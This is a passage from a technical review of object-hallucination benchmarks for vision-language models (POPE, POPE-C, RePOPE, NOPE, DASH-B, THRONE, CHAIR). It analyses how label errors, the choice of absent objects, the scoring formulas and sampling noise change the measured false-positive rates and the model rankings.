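Newer models make far fewer of these errors, but the pattern is the same. Across the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested with POPE's original labels, F averages 2.8% on the random split, 9.1% on popular and 14.7% on adversarial. (A small part of this increase comes from objects that are in the picture but missing from the labels.)

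The choice of split also changes which model wins. The table gives F1, with each model's rank among the 17 in brackets.

| Model | H | F, random → adversarial | F1, random | F1, popular | F1, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 93.5% | 4.0% → 24.1% | 94.7% (1) | 89.6% (5) | 85.9% (9) |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 95.9% | 7.1% → 33.7% | 94.5% (3) | 88.3% (12) | 83.5% (17) |
| Ovis2-8B | 86.0% | 1.5% → 8.8% | 91.7% (9) | 90.1% (1) | 88.3% (1) |
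| InternVL2.5-78B | 83.1% | 0.8% → 7.5% | 90.4% (12) | 88.6% (9) | 87.2% (3) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 79.7% | 0.7% → 4.3% | 88.4% (15) | 87.2% (14) | 86.6% (5) |

The rank correlation between the random and adversarial F1 rankings of all 17 models is −0.10, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. A model's rank on one split is therefore little help in predicting its rank on the other.

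The two splits still rank the models similarly by false positives, with a correlation of 0.88. Their F1 rankings differ because false positives affect F1 less on the random split, where F is at most 7.1% for any model while hit rates range from 77.3% to 95.9%. Random-split F1 therefore ranks these models almost entirely by how many of the labelled objects they find, and its correlation with the hit rate is 0.97.

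The mix of errors also changes with the choice of absent objects. Of the 17 models' errors, invented objects make up 17% on the random split, 40% on the popular split and 52% on the adversarial split. The rest are missed objects.

### Asking about every object in every image

A tester could avoid choosing absent objects by asking about all of them. Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024), in *THRONE*, did this with a version they call POPE-Complete, or POPE-C. They took the 5,000 images of COCO's 2017 validation set and asked about all 80 categories in each, which makes 400,000 questions per model. (Their paper is mainly about hallucination in free-form description.)

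They criticized POPE for using only 500 images and for asking about at most 12 categories per image, 15% of the total, even with all three splits combined. They also objected to its equal numbers of present and absent objects, because absent objects far outnumber present ones in real photographs. All 11 models they tested had lower precision on POPE-C, in many cases much lower, and they concluded that POPE "severely underestimates" hallucination in answers to yes/no questions.

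Precision is a poor basis for that conclusion, because it depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model. If π is the share of questions about present objects, then

precision = πH / (πH + (1 − π)F)

When the questions are balanced, π is 0.5 and cancels out, which gives the formula H / (H + F) used for POPE. When π is small, the model gives many false yes answers because there are so many absent objects, even if it is rarely wrong about any one of them.

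Rearranging the formula gives the false-positive rate, which Kaul and colleagues do not report, from the precision P and the hit rate:

F = π / (1 − π) × H × (1 − P) / P

For POPE-C, π is the average number of categories in an image divided by 80. *Microsoft COCO* (2014), the paper that introduced the dataset, gives an average of 3.5. *Adapting Dense Vision-Language Relationships for Multi-label Classification with Partial Label* (2026) gives 2.9 for the 80-category version. The older figure may be higher because the dataset's creators originally worked with 91 categories. These averages put π between 3.6% and 4.4%. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published precision and hit rate, and their ranges cover both values of π.

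| | LLaVA-1.5, POPE | LLaVA-1.5, POPE-C | LLaVA-1.3, POPE | LLaVA-1.3, POPE-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 81.9% | 58.7% | 58.0% | 7.7% |
| Hit rate | 90.8% | 85.7% | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| F1 | 86.1% | 69.7% | 73.0% | 14.3% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 2.3–2.8% | 71% | 45–54% |
| False yes answers per image | 0.6 of 3 | 1.7–2.1 of 77 | 2.1 of 3 | 34–42 of 77 |

Precision fell for both models even though their error rate per question fell too. LLaVA-1.5 was wrong about one in five absent objects on POPE and about one in forty on POPE-C.

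At 2.9 categories per image, 100 images give 290 questions about present objects and 7,710 about absent ones. LLaVA-1.5 answers yes for about 249 of the present objects and 175 of the absent ones, so about 249 of its 424 yes answers are correct, a precision of 58.7%. If it had still been wrong about 20% of the absent objects, it would have answered yes for more than 1,500 of them, and precision would have been about 14%.

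The error rate fell because most of the added questions are easy. POPE's popular and adversarial splits use objects that a model is likely to invent, whereas most of the 77 absent categories are easy to rule out, such as a giraffe in a kitchen. The images may also be easier, because POPE uses only images with more than three labelled objects and POPE-C includes simpler ones.

Whether POPE underestimates hallucination depends on what one wants to measure. It misses most of a model's false yes answers about an image because it includes so few questions about each one. If asked about every category on the list, LLaVA-1.5 would give about two false yes answers per image, and LLaVA-1.3 would give dozens. But POPE's combined score is far too high as an estimate of how likely a model is to be wrong about an absent category picked at random.

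POPE's random split already estimates that probability, since a random draw from the absent categories has on average the same error rate as the full set. In the greedy run by Yin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B said yes to 2.1% of the absent objects on the COCO random split and to 76.3% of the present ones. Putting those rates into the precision formula with POPE-C's π predicts a precision between 58% and 62%. This prediction from 1,500 random questions is close to the 58.7% that Kaul and colleagues measured with 400,000, though the match is partly luck because the hit rates of the two runs differ by nine points.

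One clear advantage of POPE-C is that a model can't get a high F1 by always saying yes. Doing so gives an F1 of 66.7% on a balanced poll but only 7% to 8% on POPE-C. LLaVA-1.3's 73.0% on POPE could pass for the score of a mediocre but working model, but its 14.3% on POPE-C is plainly close to the score for always saying yes. Accuracy would be useless on POPE-C, since a model that always said no would be right about 96% of the time.

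The low precision figures still need care. Kaul and colleagues also retrained LLaVA-1.3 to list present and absent objects before answering. On POPE-C its precision was then 13.8%, which sounds as if the model were nearly always wrong. In fact it correctly rejected about 86% to 88% of absent objects. (It found only half of the present ones, which is a more serious fault.)

Precision at a π of 4% is the right measure for software that runs a fixed checklist over every photograph, for example to tag a picture library. People, however, mostly ask about things that are likely to be in the photograph. If π is 98%, as it was for the clock questions that Goyal and colleagues examined, even a model with LLaVA-1.5's 20% false-positive rate would be right in more than 99% of its yes answers. H and F are therefore more useful to publish than precision, because a reader can combine them with whatever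 π applies, as long as the absent objects are about as difficult as those in the test.

### Object lists made by software

Which objects count as absent also depends on who or what labeled the objects in the image. Li and colleagues replaced COCO's human labels with lists from the segmentation tool SEEM. They considered the new version reliable because the splits kept their order of difficulty and the models mostly kept their ranking.

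The false-positive rates, calculated from accuracy and yes-rate, are less reassuring.

| COCO split | InstructBLIP: F, human labels | F, SEEM | MiniGPT-4: F, human labels | F, SEEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16.5% | 22.9% | 27.0% | 16.9% |
| Popular | 31.2% | 53.6% | 45.8% | 29.5% |
| Adversarial | 44.6% | 71.1% | 50.1% | 40.1% |

When SEEM's object lists replaced human labels, InstructBLIP seemed to hallucinate many more objects and MiniGPT-4 fewer. MiniGPT-4's scores still fell because it recognized only about 64% of the objects SEEM listed, down from about 83% with human labels. On the adversarial split, InstructBLIP's accuracy lead over MiniGPT-4 shrank from nearly eight points to less than one (62.5% against 61.9%).

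Li and colleagues attribute the lower scores to SEEM's finer division of scenes. That could explain MiniGPT-4's misses if SEEM lists small or obscure things as present, but it doesn't explain why InstructBLIP answered yes for 71% of the adversarial absent objects. Some of those objects may actually have been in the images. If SEEM fails to detect a chair beside a dining table, the chair counts as absent, and the adversarial rule is especially likely to select it because chairs often appear with tables. Only a manual check of SEEM's lists could establish how often this happened.

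The results were similar on the other two image sets, where SEEM supplied all the lists. On GQA's adversarial split, InstructBLIP scored 64.3%, with an F of 65%. BLIP, a smaller model fine-tuned on ordinary visual questions, scored 82.4% on the same split, with an F of 24%. The questions were therefore largely answerable, and mistakes in the lists can't explain all of InstructBLIP's false yes answers.

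### Questions that take the object for granted

POPE asks directly whether an object is present, but a user might instead ask "Where is the spoon in the picture?" when there is no spoon. *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Lovenia, Dai and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test of about 29,500 such questions, whose correct answers are words such as "none", "nobody" or "nowhere". These answers make up only about 0.4% of the total in older collections of visual questions.

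They generated the questions with ChatGPT, starting from captions and object labels for photographs in the OpenImages collection. When they asked for a complete question in one step, human annotators judged only about half of the results valid. A two-step procedure did much better, with 92% valid in a sample of 150:

1. ChatGPT lists objects that the caption does not mention, and that are closely related, loosely related or unrelated to the scene.
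2. A program inserts each object into a question template written by a person, and ChatGPT rephrases the result.

The ten models tested on NOPE gave exactly correct answers to only 0% to 5.1% of its own questions. Adding similar questions from older datasets raised the best overall score to 9.5%. The top scorer on NOPE's own questions was a version of InstructBLIP, although another version of the same model had correctly rejected 84% of absent objects on POPE's random split.

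Much of that gap probably comes from the form of the question and the scoring. Asking where the spoon is implies that there is one, so the model has to contradict the user as well as look at the picture. Lovenia and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring is also strict enough to give no credit for "There is no spoon in the picture" if the expected answer is "Nowhere". When they accepted any word from their list of negative answers, the best overall score rose from 9.5% to 17.9%. That is still low, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining failures were correct sentences in the wrong form rather than answers naming an object that wasn't there.

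Models did somewhat better on questions about people and numbers than on those about colours, objects or places. Lovenia and colleagues suggest this is because people and numbers have a narrower range of likely answers. This is another reason to doubt that the low scores measure vision alone, since the score for the same picture can depend on what the question asks about the missing object.

The comparison of related and unrelated objects is more useful for judging POPE. All the models fine-tuned on visual questions did worse when the missing object was closely related to the scene, and did about equally well when it was loosely related or unrelated. This supports the idea behind POPE's adversarial split, using photographs, labels and a form of question that differ from POPE's. The differences were small among the other models, but most of those scored too close to zero for a large difference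 to appear.

### Searching for pictures that fool the model

The tests described so far start with an image and choose an object to ask about. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) starts with an object and searches for images without it that make a model answer yes. One version of the search first generates artificial images that mislead the model, then retrieves real photographs that resemble them. The photographs that also mislead the model are grouped into clusters of similar scenes, so that each cluster represents a systematic error rather than an isolated one.

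They ran it on PaliGemma-3B and two LLaVA-NeXT models, for 380 kinds of object, and found more than 19,000 clusters containing 950,000 images. From these they made a benchmark, DASH-B, which covers 70 kinds of object and has 1,341 images that lack the object and 1,341 that contain it. The table compares DASH-B with POPE, using POPE's original labels and the average of its three splits.

| Model | POPE: H | POPE: F | DASH-B: H | DASH-B: F | DASH-B: accuracy |
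|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | – | – | 95.7% | 23.0% | 86.3% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 93.5% | 14.4% | 97.8% | 42.7% | 77.5% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 83.1% | 4.3% | 97.8% | 49.7% | 74.1% |
| Ovis2-8B | 86.0% | 5.1% | 98.0% | 55.2% | 71.4% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 79.7% | 2.7% | 96.8% | 59.1% | 68.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 87.9% | 10.2% | 96.9% | 89.6% | 53.7% |

PaliGemma2-3B had the lowest false-positive rate of all 17 models on POPE, yet on DASH-B it answered yes for 59% of the absent objects. InternVL2.5-26B's false-positive rate was five times as high as PaliGemma2-3B's on POPE but lower on DASH-B. Across the 12 models with clearly matching entries for both tests, the rank correlation between the two false-positive rates is −0.2, so a low rate on POPE did not predict a low rate on DASH-B. These 12 exclude PaliGemma-3B and the LLaVA-NeXT models, which were either targets of the search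 or close relatives of its targets.

This may be partly because the models that seemed cautious on COCO are not cautious in general. PaliGemma2-3B found fewer than 80% of COCO's labelled objects but 97% of those in DASH-B. The COCO objects may be smaller or more often mislabelled. Augustin and colleagues also used a different question, "Can you see a object in this image", with the object's name filled in, and told the models to answer only yes or no. This wording could shift the threshold for answering yes.

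A false-positive rate from DASH-B does not estimate how often a model errs in ordinary use, because every absent-object image was chosen for having triggered a hallucination. High rates are therefore partly a result of the selection, most of all for the models that the search targeted. LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna's rate of 89.6% shows that the search found its weaknesses, but is little evidence of how common such photographs are. The test is more informative for GPT-4o-mini, which the search did not target. It still answered yes for nearly a quarter of the absent objects, so some of the images that cause hallucinations in small open models also cause them in a commercial one.

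### How much room is left on POPE

On the random split, models have almost no room to improve on absent objects. PaliGemma2-3B gave 10 false yes answers to 1,500 questions, and PaliGemma-3B gave 11. A difference that small could easily be due to chance or a few wrong labels. Neuhaus and Hein suggest that these questions are saturated, meaning so easy that they don't separate the models.

The highest accuracy among their 17 models was 94.7% on the random split, 90.5% on popular and 88.6% on adversarial. Wrong labels account for some of the remaining errors. Later results are higher. In 2026, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on POPE-style questions, and it reached 93.9% on the popular split. In Park and colleagues' tests, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 94.6% on typed questions with corrected labels.

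DASH-B leaves more room for improvement, particularly on hallucination. About 84% of GPT-4o-mini's errors on it are yes answers about absent objects, whereas most errors on POPE's random split are missed objects. But the DASH-B leaderboard is out of date. In February 2026, it included no models from 2026, and the top model was still GPT-4o-mini, a small model from July 2024. Its score of 86.3% is therefore a poor guide to what the strongest current models would score.

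## How far do wrong labels distort the scores?

About one in eleven of POPE's "yes" labels is wrong. Neuhaus and Hein had two people re-examine all 500 COCO photographs and agree on a new label of yes, no or ambiguous for each question. The counts in the table are calculated from their published percentages and totals.

| POPE's label | Split | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | All three (same questions) | 1,154 (76.9%) | 139 (9.3%) | 207 (13.8%) |
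| No | Random | 1,476 (98.4%) | 5 (0.3%) | 19 (1.3%) |
| No | Popular | 1,395 (93.0%) | 39 (2.6%) | 66 (4.4%) |
| No | Adversarial | 1,358 (90.5%) | 33 (2.2%) | 109 (7.3%) |

Over the three splits together, 1.7% of the "no" labels were wrong and 4.3% ambiguous.

Most of the wrong "yes" labels come from look-alikes or related objects. COCO's annotators labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, a mouse and keyboard as a laptop, parsley as broccoli, and a kite carried over someone's shoulder as an umbrella. Wrong "no" labels come from objects that are easy to overlook, such as people behind glass, chairs hidden behind a tennis player, or a sliver of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous cases depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear or an airport vehicle counts as a car. COCO's annotators were inconsistent about both.

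The corrected benchmark, RePOPE, reverses the wrong labels and drops the ambiguous questions. That leaves 2,774 questions in the random split, 2,727 in the popular one and 2,684 in the adversarial one.

### Look-alikes that counted as hits

When a photograph shows parsley but the label says broccoli, a model that answers yes to broccoli gets a hit, and one that answers no is marked down for missing an object. Under the corrected label, the yes is a false positive. The old labels therefore favoured models that say yes to look-alikes.

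The table shows how much this matters for two InternVL2.5 models on the random split. Each model's answers are the same in both of its rows.

| Model | Labels | Hits | False positives | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | Original | 1,402 of 1,500 | 60 of 1,500 | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| | Corrected | 1,150 of 1,159 | 111 of 1,615 | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | Original | 1,246 of 1,500 | 12 of 1,500 | 91.1% | 90.4% |
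| | Corrected | 1,090 of 1,159 | 33 of 1,615 | 96.3% | 95.5% |

The 26B model found 156 more objects than the 78B model on the original labels, but only 60 more on the corrected labels. The difference of about 96 came from yes answers to questions whose label was wrong or debatable.

The 26B model's false positives rose by 51, from 60 to 111. Only 24 of the split's "no" labels were wrong or ambiguous, so at most 24 of the old false positives can have dropped out. The model must therefore have said yes to between 51 and 75 of the 139 objects wrongly labelled as present (37% to 54%). It said yes to only 4% of the objects the split labelled as absent, so the mislabelled photographs amount to a small, unintended set of very hard absent-object questions.

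On the adversarial split, the correction lowers the same model's false positives from 361 to 317. The look-alikes added at least 51 false positives there too, so the correction must have removed at least 95 of the original 361. More than a quarter of the model's recorded hallucinations on that split were therefore objects that were present, or that two people could not agree were absent.

The false-positive rates on the three splits also move closer together. Averaged over the 17 models, the rate rises from 2.8% to 4.8% on random, and falls from 9.1% to 8.6% on popular and from 14.7% to 13.0% on adversarial.

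Wrong labels also limit how high a model can score by answering correctly. A model that answered every clear question correctly and agreed with COCO on every ambiguous one would still get 178 questions wrong on the original popular split, for an accuracy of 94.1%. The version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that Esmaeilkhani and Latecki trained on yes/no pairs from COCO scored 93.9%. Recognizing objects accurately is unlikely to be enough to get a model that close, because it would also have to agree with COCO on nearly all of the split's 273 ambiguous questions. More probably, the training taught the model how COCO's annotators label things, including their mistakes.

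### What happens to the ranking

The table gives each model's F1 averaged over the three splits, with its rank among the 17 in brackets.

| Model | F1, original labels | F1, corrected labels | H, original → corrected | F, original → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1% (1) | 91.3% (10) | 93.5% → 99.0% | 14.4% → 13.9% |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9% (3) | 94.2% (1) | 86.3% → 95.3% | 5.7% → 5.4% |
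| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 89.3% (7) | 89.8% (16) | 91.2% → 96.1% | 13.2% → 13.7% |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 88.8% (11) | 88.2% (17) | 95.9% → 99.8% | 20.7% → 20.6% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7% (12) | 94.1% (2) | 83.1% → 93.4% | 4.3% → 3.9% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4% (14) | 92.9% (4) | 79.7% → 90.1% | 2.7% → 2.9% |

The rank correlation between models' F1 scores on the original labels and on the corrected labels is 0.00, so a model's rank on the original labels does not help predict its rank on the corrected ones.

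Yet the models' rankings on the two rates behind F1 barely change. The rank correlation between old and new labels is 0.97 for the hit rate (H) and 0.99 for the false-positive rate (F). Models that find more objects also report more that aren't there, and the F1 formula determines how far the extra hits offset the extra false positives. The original labels exaggerated the differences in hit rate because cautious models lost points for correctly rejecting look-alikes. The new labels shrink those differences, so false positives have more effect on the F1 ranking and the cautious models move up. Comparing H and F separately would have led to much the same conclusions with either set of labels.

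Rankings on other tests built on COCO change less when labels are corrected. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled COCO's 5,000 validation images from 2017 and rescored six object detectors, programs that draw boxes around the objects they find. Most scores fell by several points, but only detectors with adjacent ranks swapped places. The detectors' original scores were more spread out, though, ranging from 28.7 to 56.9, while all 17 models on POPE lie within 4.4 points of F1.

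### Discrimination on the corrected labels

InternVL2.5-26B-MPO and PaliGemma-3B had nearly the same discrimination (d′) on the original labels, but their d′ values are further apart on the corrected labels. The table uses counts averaged over the three splits.

| Model | Labels | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | Original | 95.9% | 20.7% | 2.56 | −0.46 |
| | Corrected | 99.8% | 20.6% | 3.66 | −1.01 |
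| PaliGemma-3B | Original | 77.3% | 3.1% | 2.62 | +0.56 |
| | Corrected | 86.7% | 3.4% | 2.94 | +0.35 |

Nearly all of the 61 misses counted against InternVL came from wrong or ambiguous labels, and on the corrected set it misses fewer than three objects per split. When H is near 100%, a small change in it is a large change in standard deviations, so the wrong labels had understated InternVL's ability more than PaliGemma's.

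The d′ of 3.66 is fragile for the same reason. With one miss instead of three, it would be about 4.0, and with eight, about 3.3. Two or three remaining label errors could account for every miss. InternVL stays ahead of PaliGemma across that range, but the size of the gap is unreliable.

InternVL2.5-26B-MPO now has the highest d′ of the 17 models and the lowest F1. At its actual threshold, it answers yes for one absent object in five. If the assumption of normal curves holds, a neutral threshold would give it an F1 of about 97% on a balanced poll, above every other model's actual score.

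### How much of a gap is chance?

Even with perfect labels, a score from a few thousand questions is only an estimate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a yes/no score as the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions. At 90% accuracy on 3,000 questions, the standard error is 0.55 points, so a 95% interval extends about 1.1 points either way. F1 can be noisier, with a standard error of about 0.75 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial split.

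The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but POPE has six about each image. If a model that gets one of them wrong is more likely to get the others wrong, the true standard error is larger. With a correlation of ρ between answers about the same image, it grows by a factor of √(1 + 5ρ), so a ρ of 0.1 would raise it from 0.55 to 0.67. POPE papers don't report ρ. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error.

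Averaging the three splits reduces the standard error less than it would if all 9,000 questions were independent, because the splits share their present-object questions. For a model that is right 90% of the time on both present-object and absent-object questions, the standard error of the average is about 0.45 points, compared with 0.32 under independence.

On the original labels, the top six models are within 0.7 points of each other in average F1, so InternVL2.5-26B's first place is not secure. On the corrected labels, the top three are within 0.1 points. Most neighbouring ranks in either list could change with a different sample of photographs.

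The reversal between the 26B and 78B models is too large to be explained by sampling error. On the random split, the 26B model leads by 3.6 points of accuracy with the original labels, more than five standard errors of the difference if the questions are independent. With the corrected labels, it trails by 0.6 points, about one standard error. On the adversarial split, the correction increases the 78B model's lead from 3.1 points to 6.2 points, about eight standard errors. A larger sample would have reduced the sampling error on the random split but not removed the 26B model's false lead.

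Those comparisons treat the two models' scores as separate samples. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, which removes the noise from questions that are easy or hard for both. If two models score about the same and exactly one of them is right on 150 of 3,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is √150/3,000, or 0.41 points, compared with 0.77 for separate samples. This error depends on which two models are compared, so a leaderboard cannot always give each model a single error bar that works for every comparison, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out.

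*SpecLook* is one of the few papers to deal with both problems. It compares two methods by counting the images on which each gets more questions right than the other, rather than by counting questions. Across POPE and two other benchmarks, with one of its two large models, its method did better than its closest rival on 157 images and worse on 64.

### What dropping the ambiguous questions does

RePOPE's results combine the effects of correcting labels and deleting ambiguous questions, and the deletions matter a good deal. The published counts imply that InternVL2.5-26B answered yes to at least 177 of the 207 ambiguous questions originally labeled yes, while InternVL2.5-78B answered yes to at most 140. Deleting those questions therefore cut the 26B model's lead over the 78B model by at least 37 correct answers, before any effect from the reversed labels.

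Deletion also makes the test easier. Questions that people disagree on tend to have middling evidence, and removing them moves the curves for present and absent objects further apart. Some of the rise in d′ for every model therefore comes from removing these questions. Deletion also discards information about whether a model will say there is a bear in a picture of a teddy bear, which a user might care about. Scoring the ambiguous questions separately would have kept that information.

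The remaining questions are no longer balanced. Only 42% to 44% of the correct answers are yes, so always answering no scores 58% on the random split, and the shortcuts for calculating H and F from accuracy and yes-rate no longer work. Neuhaus and Hein warn that accuracy on RePOPE should be treated with care for this reason. But the imbalance explains little of the change in rankings. If F1 is recalculated from the corrected H and F as if half the correct answers were yes, InternVL2.5-26B still ranks eighth and InternVL2.5-78B third.

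### Have others checked or used the new labels?

The relabelling by Penquitt and colleagues is the closest thing to an independent check, though it covers COCO's boxes and not POPE's questions. In a review of 600 images, experts found that the original annotators had missed 13.1% of visible objects. In a separate sample, 3.9% of boxes (±2.5 points) had the wrong class. Missing objects were the main problem, which seems at first to conflict with the pattern in POPE, where "yes" labels are wrong more often than "no" labels.

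Much of the difference arises because the studies count different things. The number of labelled books in COCO nearly tripled, mostly because annotators had boxed only a few of the books on a shelf, but the added labels don't change the answer to "Is there a book in the image?" POPE's questions also cover only a few of the roughly 76 categories not labelled in each photograph. Even the random split's 0.3% error rate, applied to all of them, would mean about one overlooked category for every four images.

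Penquitt and colleagues also found that annotators tend to accept a class proposed to them. For kitchen objects, proposing a class raised its share of the votes by 16.8 percentage points. If RePOPE's two annotators had the same tendency when judging a named object, they will have let some doubtful "yes" labels stand, and the 9.3% error rate for those labels is too low. Neuhaus and Hein do not report how often the two disagreed before they settled on a label.

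*SpecLook*'s results are consistent with the new labels. Its small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, answers alone when it is confident and finds no region worth enlarging. It gave 3,899 such answers on POPE, mostly "no", and 234 of them were wrong under the original labels. RePOPE reverses the label for 137 of the 234 and drops 41 as ambiguous. (The 137 includes repeats, because some questions appear in more than one split.) The accuracy of the confident answers rises from 94.0% to 98.0% under RePOPE, so the wrong labels had made the model look overconfident. The AUC of *SpecLook*'s reliability score, which is meant to pick out wrong answers, also rose, from about 0.80 to at least 0.89.

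Only some papers use RePOPE. Park and colleagues built their spoken questions from it, and Chen and colleagues' *Mask What Matters* uses it for the COCO questions but keeps the original labels for A-OKVQA and GQA. Jayakumar and Thilak used the original balanced labels in October 2026. Scores from the two sets are not comparable, even when a paper calls both POPE. In *SpecLook*'s tests, switching labels raised the adversarial accuracy of an existing agent, DeepEyes-7B, from 81.8% to 84.2% without changing its answers.

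## Do models that do well in polls also describe images truthfully?

Li and colleagues tested whether models' POPE answers match their captions, which the models write without being asked about particular objects. The answers and captions of InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 agreed closely.

| | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that got a no in the poll | 1,303 | 1,445 |
| Of those, objects that appeared in the model's captions | 0 | 5 |
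| Objects that appeared in the model's captions | 664 | 1,034 |
| Of those, objects that got a yes in the poll | 664 | 961 |

(The MiniGPT-4 figures do not quite fit together. Of the objects it mentioned, 73 did not get a yes, yet only five got a no. The other 68 answers may have been unreadable, or the two counts may cover different questions.)

This check measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. In Li and colleagues' CHAIR test, about 2.5% of the objects InstructBLIP mentioned were not in the images. At that rate, about 17 of the 664 objects were not there, and the model answered yes when asked about each of them.

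InstructBLIP's captions in the CHAIR test averaged only about eight words. A model that names one or two objects will probably choose the ones it is most sure of, so contradictions are unlikely. The result also applies only to models that answer yes and no fairly evenly. LLaVA, which said yes to almost everything, would have passed half of the check automatically.

### THRONE: scoring long descriptions

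Kaul and colleagues designed THRONE to measure hallucination in descriptions of a paragraph or more. It works in four steps:

1. The vision-language model gets each of 5,000 COCO images with the instruction "Describe this image in detail."
2. Three sizes of FLAN-T5, a language model that sees only the text, judge whether the description implies that an object is in the image. Each answers three versions of the question for each of COCO's 80 categories.
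3. If all nine answers agree, the program records a yes or a no. Otherwise it ignores that category for that description.
4. The program compares the recorded answers with COCO's labels.

The unanimity rule discards little. It removed between 2.4% and 3.6% of the judgements for nine models and 8.5% for a tenth.

Precision in THRONE is the share of described objects that are in the labels, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the description covers. Kaul and colleagues calculate both for each category, average them, and combine them in a score that gives precision more weight than F1 does:

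F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

LLaVA-1.5 had a precision of 69.9% and a recall of 56.4%, which gives an F0.5 of about 67% and an F1 of about 62%. Even the models with the best precision invented roughly one in five of the objects they described.

To check THRONE, a person reviewed 165 descriptions. THRONE and CHAIR disagreed on 110 of them, and in those 8.0% of THRONE's judgements and 23.3% of CHAIR's were wrong. They agreed on the other 55, where 2.5% of the judgements were wrong. Since the two methods agree on about 70% of all descriptions, the overall error rate is about 4% for THRONE and 9% for CHAIR, which Kaul and colleagues report as a precision of 96% and 91%. The most common source of THRONE's errors was COCO's definitions. For example, COCO counts a computer monitor as a TV, but FLAN-T5 does not.

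A photograph of a fruit stall shows how the methods differ. When asked directly, the vision-language model correctly answered that there were bananas but no person, apple or orange. But when it described the same photograph, it placed apples on the left and oranges in the middle and on the right, and added that the display would appeal to customers and shoppers. CHAIR and THRONE both detected the invented fruit, but CHAIR also counted "customers" and "shoppers" as an invented person, although the description didn't say anyone was there.

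### How weak is the link between THRONE and POPE?

Across 11 models, the rank correlation between THRONE and POPE scores was 0.2. The correlation between THRONE and POPE-C, which asks about every category, was 0.4. Kaul and colleagues conclude that doing better in polls does not lead to better descriptions, and even that the two kinds of hallucination are "often anti-correlated".

Eleven models are too few to show that the relationship is weak. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.2 runs from about −0.5 to 0.7, and for a correlation of 0.4 from about −0.3 to 0.8, so the true relationship could be fairly strong.

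Some of the disagreement also comes from the scoring formulas. POPE's F1 weights precision and recall equally, while THRONE's F0.5 favours precision. Ranking THRONE's results by F1 instead of F0.5 moves LLaVA-Mistral from first place to fourth, and the two rankings correlate at only about 0.83, even though they are based on the same descriptions.

The claim of anti-correlation seems to rest on three pairs of models in which the newer version did better on POPE and worse on THRONE. In two of the pairs, the THRONE score fell by less than a point, but in the third, LLaVA-1.5 scored 13 points higher than LLaVA-1.3 on POPE and nearly 10 points lower on THRONE.

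Even that reversal disappeared when Kaul and colleagues ran THRONE on Objects365, a photo dataset with 365 categories, where LLaVA-1.5 beat LLaVA-1.3 by 48.4% to 45.9%. They report a rank correlation of 0.90 between the COCO and Objects365 results after excluding one model as an outlier. The outlier is probably LLaVA-1.5, which came ninth on COCO and second on Objects365. With all 11 models included, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.70.

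### A training change that F1 hid

Kaul and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.3 to list objects and their locations before answering. The table shows the results, with POPE's false-positive rate F calculated from precision and recall.

| Model | THRONE precision | THRONE F0.5 | POPE F1 | POPE H | POPE F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.9% | 66.8% | 86.1% | 90.8% | 20% |
| LLaVA-1.5, retrained | 86.1% | 84.1% | 86.7% | 83.7% | 10% |
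| LLaVA-1.3 | 79.9% | 76.5% | 73.0% | 98.4% | 71% |
| LLaVA-1.3, retrained | 86.2% | 81.5% | 82.8% | 82.5% | 17% |

For LLaVA-1.5, THRONE's score rose by 17 points and POPE's F1 by less than one. The model's false-positive rate on POPE improved along with its descriptions, falling by half, but F1 barely moved because the hit rate fell too.

The size of the THRONE gain should be read with some caution because the training used COCO's own categories and boxes. Part of the gain also came from having the model write the list at test time. When the trained LLaVA-1.5 skipped the list, its THRONE score was 78.6% and its POPE F1 was 84.8%, slightly below the original model's F1.

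### Faults in the caption scores

When a poll and a caption score disagree, the caption score may be the unreliable one. Li and colleagues found that rewording the instruction can double a model's CHAIR score and change the ranking.

A model can also score well on CHAIR by describing little. Kaul and colleagues point out that a model would get a perfect score if it wrote "A natural scene" for every image but one and correctly named one object in the remaining image. Word matching causes other errors, such as counting "toilet seat" as a chair.

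Errors in CHAIR's official script matter more for newer models. Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, counted three kinds. The script treats the colour orange as a fruit, turns verbs such as "seated" and "tied" into objects, and counts a dog when a caption contains "no dog". The table covers captions of 500 COCO images.

| Model | Invented objects according to CHAIR | Miscounts among them |
|---|---|---|
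| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 431 | 9 (2%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 214 | 51 (24%) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 440 | 127 (29%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 491 | 140 (29%) |

By the official count, Qwen3-VL-8B invented slightly more objects than LLaVA-1.5-7B. Without the miscounts, it invented about a quarter fewer (313 against 422), even though its captions were more than three times as long. Still, 46% of its captions contained at least one invented object.

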